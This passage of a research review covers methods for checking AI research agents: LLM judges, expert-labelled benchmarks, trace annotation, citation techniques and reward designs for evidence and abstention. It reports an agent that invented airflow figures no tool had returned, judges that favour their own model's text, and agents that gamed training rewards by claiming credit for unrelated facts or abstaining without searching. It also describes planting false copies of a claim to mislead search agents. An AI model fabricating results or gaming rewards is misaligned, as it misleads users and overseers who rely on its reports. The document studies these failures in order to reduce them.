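A single figure for how often a judge agrees with people is less useful. If 90 percent of the claims in a test are supported, a judge that accepts every claim agrees with the correct labels 90 percent of the time but finds no errors.

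A judge's mistakes may also be systematic. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reviews research reporting that LLM judges respond to an answer's length and position and can favour text they generated themselves. A judge from the agent's model family may therefore give the agent an unfair advantage.

The judge also needs the right evidence. Madvil and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video. It never found them but answered "1325, 1250". A judge that examined only the final step had no way of confirming these numbers. It gave the agent's reasoning 2 out of 5, but still wrote that the answer "correctly represents the CFM values" (cubic feet per minute). A second check, which covered the whole run, found that no tool had returned either figure and called the answer fabricated.

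### Specialists and hidden test claims

To measure a judge's errors, evaluators need claims with reliable labels, which usually come from people. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these human labels are. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed first-author paper. Deep research agents wrote a report on each question, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

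The team selected 40 important or risky claims from each report. They also mixed in hidden test claims with known answers, which made up a quarter of all the items. Four in five of the test claims were false. The researchers made these by altering real sentences from the reports, using the kinds of mistake they had found in a pilot study:

- **Collecting evidence.** For example, the altered sentence cites an invented or irrelevant source.
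- **Analysing evidence.** It reverses cause and effect, or merges two separate facts.
- **Generalising.** It drops a qualification, or extends a finding to a field where nobody has tested it.

The team chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic, as the true test claims. They used a language model to check that the source supported each statement, then checked each one themselves. The specialists knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them. They could look things up but had no AI system to help them.

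The specialists judged 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. Because only one claim in five was true, someone who rejected everything would have scored about 80 percent, if any rejection counted as correct. The specialists must have judged between 51 and 76 percent of the altered claims correctly, depending on how well they did on the true ones. So even in their own fields they accepted or mislabelled many false statements. Faulty test claims probably don't explain these errors, because the specialists confirmed the intended answers when the team showed them the hidden claims after the test.

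Huang and colleagues argue that checking a report's claims is too demanding. One claim can take hours to check, and a report may contain hundreds of claims. Having several specialists label each claim would help, but few people know enough about any one narrow subject. Even specialists who agree could all be making the same mistake.

The team therefore made the labels revisable. Each claim in their benchmark has a label (supported, inconclusive or contradictory) and a written rationale. When a new checking agent disagrees with a label, it has to submit its own verdict and evidence. An auditor, who may be a specialist or another agent, compares the two rationales and accepts the new one if its evidence is better. If Bₜ is the current version of the benchmark and ΔBₜ is the set of accepted revisions, the next version is

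Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ ⊕ ΔBₜ,

where ⊕ means that the revised entries replace the old ones. Only then does the team score the new agent, using the updated labels.

When specialists acted as auditors, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 to 90.9 percent over four rounds. Comparing two arguments is easier than searching the literature from scratch. But the agents that supplied the arguments improved between rounds too, so the gain doesn't come from auditing alone. Planted errors may also be easier to settle than real disputes in a field.

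If a benchmark's labels can be revised, an agent that argues persuasively for a wrong verdict could change the benchmark in its own favour. Scores from different versions also aren't directly comparable, so Huang and colleagues tie each result to a version and keep a log of changes.

DeepFact-Eval, a checking agent, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and has a model summarise them. Because the summaries may omit what it needs, it then asks detailed questions about each document, and either searches again or gives a verdict. On its developers' benchmark, it was 14.3 percentage points more accurate than GPTResearcher, a general research agent that they adapted for checking, and 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, an older fact-checking system.

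DeepFact labels claims based on the wider scientific literature rather than on support from a cited page, so a claim can match its source exactly and still fail because later studies contradict the source. It also gives a whole sentence the label of its weakest part. Both choices make its error rates hard to compare with those from a citation check.

### Labelling the trace

Checking the report can show that a claim lacks support, but not where the mistake began. To find that, people read the trace and label each error. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering labeled 148 traces. Most came from a deep research agent answering GAIA questions, and the rest from an agent fixing software faults. The annotators found 841 errors and recorded the step, the category, the evidence and how much harm each error did.

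The categories include misinterpreted tool output, poor retrieval, invented tool results, and system faults such as a failed login. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of the 841 errors (42 percent). These counts don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the team gave the software agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke errors.

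Labelling and verification took almost two hours per trace. The annotators didn't check web content outside the trace, so they could notice that an agent had misread a page but not that the page itself was wrong.

Deshpande and colleagues then asked models to find the errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the step and the category right 18.3 percent of the time on the GAIA traces and 5.0 percent of the time on the software traces. Many traces were too long for some models to read. Madvil and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Deepchecks, repeated the test to compare newer models with their own system, which uses GPT-5.4 to judge each step separately and adds some checks of the whole run.

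| Judge | GAIA traces: right step | GAIA: right step and category | Software traces: right step | Software: right step and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 25.9% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
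| GPT-5.4 in the Deepchecks system | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

Newer models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when they had to read a whole trace at once. Splitting up the task helped GPT-5.4 greatly. *AgentHallu* similarly found that GPT-5 located more errors when it read one step at a time.

The size of the improvement is less certain, partly because the company was testing its own product. Madvil and colleagues define their scores as the share of flagged errors that match an annotated one, so a system could score well by flagging a few obvious errors and missing most of the others. On a measure that also penalises missed categories, the gain over GPT-5.4 with the whole trace was much smaller, from 0.434 to 0.547 on the GAIA traces, where 1 is perfect.

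Even a flawless judge might not get a perfect score, because the annotators labelled errors inconsistently. In one trace, the agent repeatedly called a scrolling tool with invalid inputs. The annotators attached the error to the tool's step twice and later to the model's step, although the cause was the same. In another, the agent skipped a planned search and answered from memory. The annotators labelled this both as deviating from the goal and as failing to follow instructions, so one mistake was counted as two.

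### Three labels for misread output

Studies use labelled traces to estimate how often agents misread what their tools return, but they define this error in different ways. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed runs from tasks including retail customer service, faults in cloud services, and web and file tasks. They assigned each run to one of nine categories, based on the first failure from which the agent never recovered. The category "misinterpretation of tool output" covers wrong reasoning about the output of the agent's own tools or another agent's.

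This category accounted for 52 of the 170 runs, more than any other category. It made up 20.5 percent of the failed customer service runs, 33.3 percent of the cloud service runs, 34.1 percent of the web and file runs, and 33.3 percent of a mixed group taken from two earlier datasets.

TOOLMATH has no single label for misread output. Choi and colleagues use "thought error" for reasoning that contradicts an observation, wrong reasoning in general, and invented tool results. A second label, "observation omission", applies when the model continues for two or more steps without using a result it has received. Confusing two columns of a table would probably count as a thought error, as would many quite different mistakes.

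Pitre and colleagues have a separate label for cases where an agent misreads tool or evidence output. It appeared in only 14 of 3,211 failed debates.

| Study | Closest label | Failed runs | Labels per run | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues | Misinterpretation of tool output | 170 | One | 52 (30.6%) |
| Choi and colleagues | Thought error; observation omission | 100 per model | Several | No separate count |
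| Pitre and colleagues | Tool or evidence output misread | 3,211 | Several | 14 (0.4%) |

Adding the first and last rows would give 66 of 3,381 runs, or about 2 percent, which describes neither group. The two studies also count errors differently. If an agent misreads a page, notices and recovers, Barke and colleagues don't use that mistake to classify the run, whereas Pitre and colleagues can label it along with every other error in the debate.

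Researchers also draw the boundaries between labels differently. If the plant agent took a figure from a story about the company's other plant, the error would probably count as a misinterpretation in the first study. Pitre and colleagues have a separate label for matching evidence to the wrong entity or question, within a category that appeared in 715 of their failed debates. Their category for weak or invented support appeared in 567. These larger categories probably include some errors that other researchers would call misreadings.

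The agents also had different opportunities to misread tool output. Agents in the first study depended on tools throughout, while many of the debates had no tools, which left little output to misread. Both studies count failed runs rather than individual observations, so neither percentage is the chance that an agent will misread the next page it opens.

People can apply any one of these schemes consistently. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of Barke and colleagues' runs, and their average agreement was 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that they understood the categories in the same way, but another team could agree just as closely using different categories.

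Automatic labels can make comparisons harder still. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of traces from AI systems doing scientific work, puts misinterpreted output in the same category as wrong parameters and malformed calls. Its software finds errors by searching for error messages and phrases such as "let me correct", so it is more likely to count a misreading that the agent notices and fixes than one the agent never notices.

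### Re-running and recalculating

Re-running the tools worked well for the PHREEQC simulator calls, but a live web search can return different results even if the agent made no mistake. Recalculating a result from the recorded output avoids this problem.

AgentRx, a diagnostic system from Barke and colleagues, can check what an agent reports against what its tools returned. In one run, an agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx generated a check that counted the options in the tool's response, and the count didn't match. The system generates such checks from the tools' descriptions, any rules the agent has to follow and the trace of the run. Code handles exact comparisons, and a language model handles the rest. A judge then receives the failed checks with the evidence for each.

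With these checks, GPT-5 found the decisive step in 42.7 percent of the customer service runs, compared with 29.9 percent without them. On the web and file runs, the rate rose only from 32.6 to 36.4 percent. The cost per run rose from 5 to 18 cents. On the customer service runs, the judge correctly classified 100 percent of the cases of misinterpreted tool output with the checks and 66.7 percent without them, although only eight runs had this label. The checks could also mislead the judge. In one run, an agent wrongly concluded that it had downloaded a PDF, but the failed checks pointed to a safety block much later in the run, and the judge attributed the failure to that block instead.

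### Checking the judge's own evidence

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, published in October 2026, describes SAURON, a checker that Sanayei and colleagues built for agents that act as personal assistants. SAURON grades a run against a list of criteria and can examine both the trace and the final state of the user's files and data. Its judge has to prove its statements before it can use them.

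In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report. The agent replies that it has updated the report. One criterion is that the total for Amazon purchases in the report must match the account data. SAURON checks it as follows:

1. An investigator model searches the saved report and finds a total of $1,147. It then searches the trace and finds that the account tool returned $1,832.48.
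2. It submits each figure as a separate claim, with the exact place where it found it.
3. A verifier retrieves the text from that place. It compares exact values by code. For claims that need interpretation, it asks a separate model, which receives only the claim and the passage.
4. If the passage doesn't support the claim, the verifier rejects it and gives the investigator a reason.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict, and another check accepts it only if the verified claims are sufficient. Here the totals differ, so the agent has failed the criterion.

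The separate model in step 3 doesn't receive the investigator's earlier reasoning, which might otherwise bias it toward accepting a weak claim. Searching for short passages also keeps the full trace out of the context window.

The team compared SAURON with four other checkers on 100 runs, using human labels for 2,586 criteria. All the checkers used GPT-5.6 Sol. Each checker's score is its F1, which combines the share of reported failures that were real with the share of real failures found.

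| Checker | Evidence available | F1, all criteria | F1, criteria about the agent's actions | Cost for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Final state and trace | 0.96 | 0.97 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.90 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.92 | 0.88 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | Agent's response only | 0.65 | 0.77 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 | 0.82 | $235 |

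Autorubric did poorly because a short reply such as "report updated" contains little evidence of what happened. But Agent-as-a-Judge did even worse with access to the same sources as SAURON, so giving a judge the trace isn't enough.

The researchers also planted failures in 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. SAURON detected 97 percent of the failures and raised a false alarm on 2 percent of the clean runs. On TRAIL's traces, it beat Gandalf and the benchmark's original judge. Its TRAIL scores aren't comparable with Deepchecks', because Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of annotated errors a checker finds, while Deepchecks measures the share of a checker's flags that are correct.

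The main tests used simulated personal data, so they don't show how well SAURON would check a long report based on web pages. The verifier can confirm that a passage contains a claim, but it can't detect whether the investigator missed a better passage elsewhere. If the investigator runs out of budget, SAURON counts the remaining criteria as failed, which could lower an agent's score on long runs.

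False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use than in a test where half the runs contain a planted failure. If SAURON still detected 97 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the other runs, and one run in ten contained a failure, about 84 percent of the flagged runs would contain a real one. If only one run in a hundred did, that share would fall to about 33 percent.

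## What reduces these errors, and by how much

Developers can reduce these errors by changing the text a tool returns, the way the agent writes, the checks on its draft, or the model's training. Experiments on these remedies use different agents and questions, so we can't rank the remedies by the size of their effects, but we can say which error each one reduces and what its drawbacks are.

### Returning passages with their location

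Anthropic's *Citations* feature splits plain text and PDFs supplied by a developer into sentences. Claude can then cite the exact sentences for claims in its answer, with their location given as a range of characters in plain text or pages in a PDF. Misquotation should be rare because the model generates only a short reference, which the software converts into the quoted text and its location. Anthropic says Claude also automatically cites results from a developer's own search tool if the tool returns them in a specific format.

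In the article about the battery plant's energy use, a citation of the company's figure would include the words "According to the company", which the snippet had dropped. The citation would omit the auditors' reply, which is in the next sentence, unless the model cited both sentences.

The feature costs little, because it adds only a few input tokens and the quoted text doesn't count as output. But it doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking for only JSON may produce few citations or none. Claude also can't cite images, scanned pages without extractable text, or the title and background notes that a developer attaches to a document. For example, Claude can use a publication date that appears only in those notes, but can't cite it.

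Anthropic's documentation doesn't report how far the feature reduces unsupported claims. A claim can still go beyond the real quotation beside it, as most of Claude Opus 5's claims did in *Verifiable by Construction*. An exact location also doesn't help much if the tool returned a summary, because the citation then leads to the summary instead of the page. When a tool writes the same value to several files, as PHREEQC did, the agent may need to know which file is authoritative.

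### Choosing the quotation before writing the sentence

Models usually write a sentence and its citation together, or write the sentence and look for a source afterwards. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order:

1. The model copies relevant passages from the documents. Code searches the documents for each passage and drops any it can't find.
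2. The model groups the passages, with one group for each planned sentence.
3. It writes one sentence from each group, and the passages in the group become the citation.

The team compared an existing method that cites whole documents against a version that combined the last two steps. Both used Google's Gemini model. The team timed human annotators as they judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence.

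| Task | Citation method | Sentences with full support | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions | Quotations first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Summarising several documents | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summarising several documents | Quotations first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

Checking took 41 percent less time for answers and 53 percent less for summaries with the new method than with the older one. Support from the cited text rose for answers but fell for summaries. The fall is partly due to a harder test, since a few phrases from a document are less likely to contain a fact than the whole document. For summaries, the older method cited an average of 844 tokens per sentence, and the new method cited 75.

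The annotators rejected 109 sentences written from quotations. About 42 percent of these were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the quotation or an adjacent one. The text around the quotations was still in the model's input while it wrote, and the model sometimes used that text without citing it.

The method is slower than writing in one go because it needs several model calls. How well it works depends on the model. When Slobodkin and colleagues trained a much smaller model to follow the steps, only 45 to 53 percent of the sentences in its answers passed an automatic test for support, compared with 79 to 89 percent of Gemini's.

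### One claim, quoted and checked

Suppose the plant agent still has its faulty search summary, with its claim that auditors confirmed the 30 percent saving. This time the agent fetches the article, and the harness requires it to quote from the article before writing its answer.

| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quote | The agent offers two quotations from "the article": "Auditors found that the plant cut energy use per cell by 30 percent" and "a pilot line at the plant cut the energy used per battery cell by up to 30 percent in 2023". | |
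| 2. Match | Code searches the article for both. | It finds only the second and drops the first. |
| 3. Write | The agent writes, "In 2023, a pilot line at the plant cut energy use per cell by up to 30 percent." | A checker compares the sentence with the quotation and accepts it. |
| 4. Conclude | The agent ends the report with "The plant makes its cells with 30 percent less energy" and attaches the same quotation. | The code finds the quotation again and accepts it. |

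The procedure catches the invented audit finding in step 2 without requiring judgement. It misses the conclusion in step 4, which applies a genuine quotation about one pilot line in one year to the whole plant today. An LLM judge that compares the conclusion with the quotation should reject the conclusion, but a lenient judge may accept it because the two share a subject and a number.

The sentence in step 3 would pass even a perfect comparison, because the quotation leaves out that the figure came from the company and that auditors found no such gain on the main line. A checker has to reopen the article and read the surrounding text to discover this.

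### Reopening sources and searching for better ones

The simplest check of a draft fetches each cited page again and has a model compare it with the sentence that cites it. This takes at least one fetch and one model call per citation, and it can remove correct citations as well as bad ones. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge citations that computer scientists had written in their own papers. It accepted no wrong citations, but it accepted only 16 to 17 percent of the correct ones when it read the cited paper's abstract and 36 to 38 percent when it read the full text. The researchers attribute the wrong rejections to the model's limited knowledge of the subject, which led it to reject sources over small differences in terminology.

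CiteGuard checks a citation by hiding it and searching for the paper that a human author would have cited there. It can search titles and abstracts, search the text of papers, and retrieve the sentences around the claim. If it finds the same paper the draft cites, that is evidence for the citation. If it finds a different one, the draft's author can compare the two.

The team tested CiteGuard on 130 excerpts, each with one missing citation. With GPT-4o, it found the original paper 45.1 percent of the time, compared with 35.4 percent for an earlier agent. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it reached 68.1 percent, close to the human score of 69.2 percent. Switching models therefore raised accuracy more than the new search actions did. On 50 further items, including biomedical, physics and mathematics excerpts, CiteGuard beat the earlier agent by only three points.

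A search can also succeed by finding a different paper that is suitable. Annotators judged at least one of CiteGuard's first five suggestions suitable for 87.8 percent of the excerpts when it used the model Kimi-K2. Letting the model read whole papers instead of searching within them raised its accuracy by about three points and doubled the number of tokens it used.

CiteGuard addresses misattribution, but it could miss a misread result. A sentence that gives a paper's result as 30 percent instead of 13 would probably still lead it to the same paper. A checker that compares exact values, such as SAURON, is better suited to that error.

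### Helpers for particular failures

Some developers add other models that help the agent while it works. Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, chose these helpers by studying an agent's failures. They first ran the agent alone. Four analysts, each a language model, then examined the failed runs, and each looked for one type of failure:

- breaking the rules of the task
- extracting the wrong information from complex tool output
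- misunderstanding the user or inventing details
- stopping before the work was finished

Another model decided which failures mattered most, and a last one picked the helpers for the next run. The second type includes miscounting items and taking a value from the wrong record, the kinds of misreading the plant agent made with its table of employees. One of the available helpers rewrites tool output to make it easier to read.

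The next table gives success rates on simulated customer-service tasks, averaged over five runs. In the self-review condition, the agent reviewed and revised its own work without helpers.

| Model | Airline: alone | Self-review | FAMA | Retail: alone | Self-review | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 33.2% | 37.6% | 17.2% | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.4% | 21.2% | 36.8% | 25.2% | 32.1% | 37.9% |
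| Qwen3-32B | 30.4% | 25.2% | 26.8% | 38.0% | 26.7% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.4% | 28.0% | 29.2% | 43.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% |

FAMA beat the agent working alone in seven of the eight comparisons, but none of the best configurations included the helper that rewrites tool output. On these tasks, the best configurations used a memory of the user's recent messages, often with a helper that extracts the rules. Three combinations that included the output helper did worse with Qwen3-14B. The results show that targeted help can work, but they give no evidence that the output helper reduces misreading.

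The gains may also be smaller in other settings. The helpers ran on the 72-billion-parameter model, so the smaller agents had help from a stronger model. The team also seems to have chosen the helpers based on failures on the same tasks it used for the final scores. The largest gain, about 27 points on another benchmark, is eight more successes on 30 tasks.

Saeidi and colleagues report an overhead of about 30 percent, which is the helpers' share of all tokens generated. The whole system generated more than twice as many tokens as Qwen3-32B working alone. Airline tasks took 91 seconds on average instead of 60.

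### When the checker makes the same mistake

A common objection to all such checks is that language models will overlook the kinds of errors they tend to make. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of unsupported claims. If their misses are independent, only 4 percent get past both. If they miss the same claims, the second checker adds nothing and 20 percent still get past.

If a model can't detect its own mistakes, self-review should help it less than review by a different model. The self-review results test this only in part. With self-review, success rates rose in five of the eight comparisons, including by 14 points for Qwen3-4B on retail tasks, but Qwen3-32B's fell on both sets of tasks, by 5 and 11 points. These results don't show whether a different model would have done better, because none reviewed the same drafts.

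Saeidi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini identified the same main failures and recommended the same helpers. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because both models come from OpenAI and may make the same errors.

Checkers can also share the writer's evidence, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with planted documents, where a checker from another company would have had the same problem. A stronger test of the objection would be to give the same drafts, with known errors, to the model that wrote them and to a different model equally good at finding errors in general. If the writer missed more of its own errors, the objection would apply to the model itself, not only to its sources.

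### Rewarding supported steps

Many search agents are trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) added a reward for intermediate steps in *Chaining the Evidence*. Their questions combine several clues, such as a person's birthplace and a film that person made. A language model splits each question into separate facts in advance. An attempt gets credit for a fact if its final response names the people or things involved, the pages it cites support the fact, and a chain of supported facts links that fact to the answer.

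Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, f the share of facts that earn credit, and m the highest such share among the attempts at the same question. The reward is

R = (1 − α)c + αc(f / m).

The researchers set α to 0.3. An attempt with the right answer and four of ten facts scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the best attempt has eight of the facts. An attempt with a wrong answer scores zero, even if its citations are good.

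The agents also answered more questions correctly. With the longer of two context limits, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 24.8 percent on BrowseComp, compared with 18.9 percent after training on answers alone. Across four benchmarks, it gained an average of 6.0 points, and a 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.0.

Training on answers alone made the evidence worse. The researchers took BrowseComp questions that every version of the larger agent could solve, and counted how many pages each version cited and how many of the roughly ten facts per question passed all three tests.

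| Version of the agent | Pages cited | Facts passing all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Rewarded for answers alone | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Rewarded for supported facts too | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Even the best version established only about half of the facts behind its correct answers.

Small changes to the reward had large effects. Without the requirement to link facts to the answer, the 4-billion-parameter agent learned to collect credit for unrelated people and things that fit a single clue, and its BrowseComp score fell from 17.5 to 15.1 percent. The score fell to 13.3 percent when wrong answers could also earn credit for facts, below the 14.7 percent from rewarding answers alone. The researchers also counted at most 20 cited addresses per response so that the agent couldn't gain by citing everything.

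The method requires a judge to read the cited pages for every attempt during training. In a manual review of ten traces, the judge's decisions about support were right 95.1 percent of the time. The reward covers only the facts in the question, so it doesn't penalize other unsupported claims in the agent's explanation or reward the agent for abstaining.

### Rewarding justified abstention

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn no reward, an agent can only gain by guessing. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a version that other researchers had trained on correct answers. The trained version answered 41 of 80 test questions correctly, up from 33, but abstained on only three, down from 15.

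Rewarding abstention is the obvious way to reduce these errors, but an agent can earn that reward without searching. In one study, a 3-billion-parameter model that always received half a point for answering "I don't know" abstained on 53.1 percent of questions. Its accuracy was 30.6 percent, compared with 44.8 percent under the study's full method.

BAPO gives the half point for abstaining only if none of the model's eight attempts at a question is right. It mostly withholds this reward early in training, while the model is still learning to search, and later withholds it for questions on which the attempts give many different answers. About three quarters of the model's abstentions were on questions that a model trained only on answers also failed in five tries. On the other quarter, the agent might have found the answer with more effort.

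The method in Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, called AWA-RL, makes the reward depend on the question. If p is the share of attempts that the model got right before this training, abstaining earns

r = 1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. A second adjustment lowers the reward if the model abstains too often overall and raises it if the model abstains too rarely. Leaving that aside, answering earns p on average, so abstaining pays better when p < 1 − p^γ. With γ = 1, that means any question the model gets right less than half the time. With γ = 0.2, the value that worked best, the threshold is about a quarter.

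AWA-RL training raised the abstention rate from 1.2 to 19.2 percent in a model that had first learned from examples of good searches. Per 1,000 questions, the model gave about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. A fixed reward for abstaining was much harder to control. A reward of only 0.05 led a model that had not learned from those examples to abstain on 99.9 percent of the questions.

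Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, also trained agents not to be swayed by repetition. They took questions that agents could answer from Wikipedia, added eight reworded copies of a false claim to the collection, and left the page with the right answer in place. Between 58 and 73 percent of previously correct answers changed to the false one. The agents often stopped searching once a passage stated an answer. If they reached the original page, eight copies misled them no more often than one.

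The training first shows the model examples of searches that continue past the copies. It then uses these rewards:

- 1 for a right answer after retrieving the page that supports it, or for abstaining when that page is missing
- 0.25 for a right answer without having retrieved the page
- 0 for abstaining when the answer was available
- −λ for a wrong answer, with λ = 0.1

A right answer earns the agent 1 if it has the page and 0.25 if it doesn't, and a wrong answer loses 0.1. Answering therefore has a positive expected reward when the agent's chance of being right is above about 9 percent with the page, or about 29 percent without it. These low thresholds may be why the agent still guesses a lot. The 7-billion-parameter agent abstained on 37.6 percent of questions when the evidence was deleted, compared with 27.8 percent when it was present. An agent trained on the same questions but rewarded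 only for its answers abstained on 1.4 percent when the evidence was missing.

With eight false copies, EchoSpec reduced the share of correct answers that changed to the false one to 28.9 percent. A filter that removes clusters of similar passages, used with the untrained model, reduced it to 22.8 percent. But the filter can't fetch the page that the copies displaced, and overall accuracy with it was 9.4 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for EchoSpec. Using both reduced the share of changed answers to 12.8 percent and raised accuracy to 19.0 percent.

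The next table compares each training method with training that rewards answers alone. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Method | Model size | Accuracy: answers alone | Accuracy: new reward | Precision: answers alone | Precision: new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported steps (BrowseComp) | 30 billion | 18.9% | 24.8% | not reported | not reported |
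| BAPO (four benchmarks) | 7 billion | 51.7% | 50.5% | 51.7% | 57.8% |
| AWA-RL (three benchmarks) | 7 billion | 55.2% | 52.9% | 55.9% | 66.2% |
| EchoSpec (seven benchmarks) | 7 billion | 36.5% | 34.9% | 37.2% | 47.1% |

Rewarding supported steps raised accuracy. A reward for abstaining raised precision by six to ten points but lowered accuracy by one to two. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Xuan and colleagues' reward for calibrated confidence trains the agent to warn users another way, by answering and saying how sure it is.

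A model may stop abstaining when its harness changes. When Yang and colleagues ran the published AWA-RL model on questions whose evidence they had deleted, it never explicitly refused. Most runs ended before it could answer or abstain, because it tried to run a fifth search when the limit was four (59.6 percent of runs) or its text exceeded a length limit (13.6 percent). In the remaining 26.8 percent, it gave a wrong answer. It also abstained on about 1 percent or less of ordinary questions, far below the rate its developers reported. The published model may differ from the one in the developers' main results, or whether it abstains may depend on the prompt and search limits it had in training.
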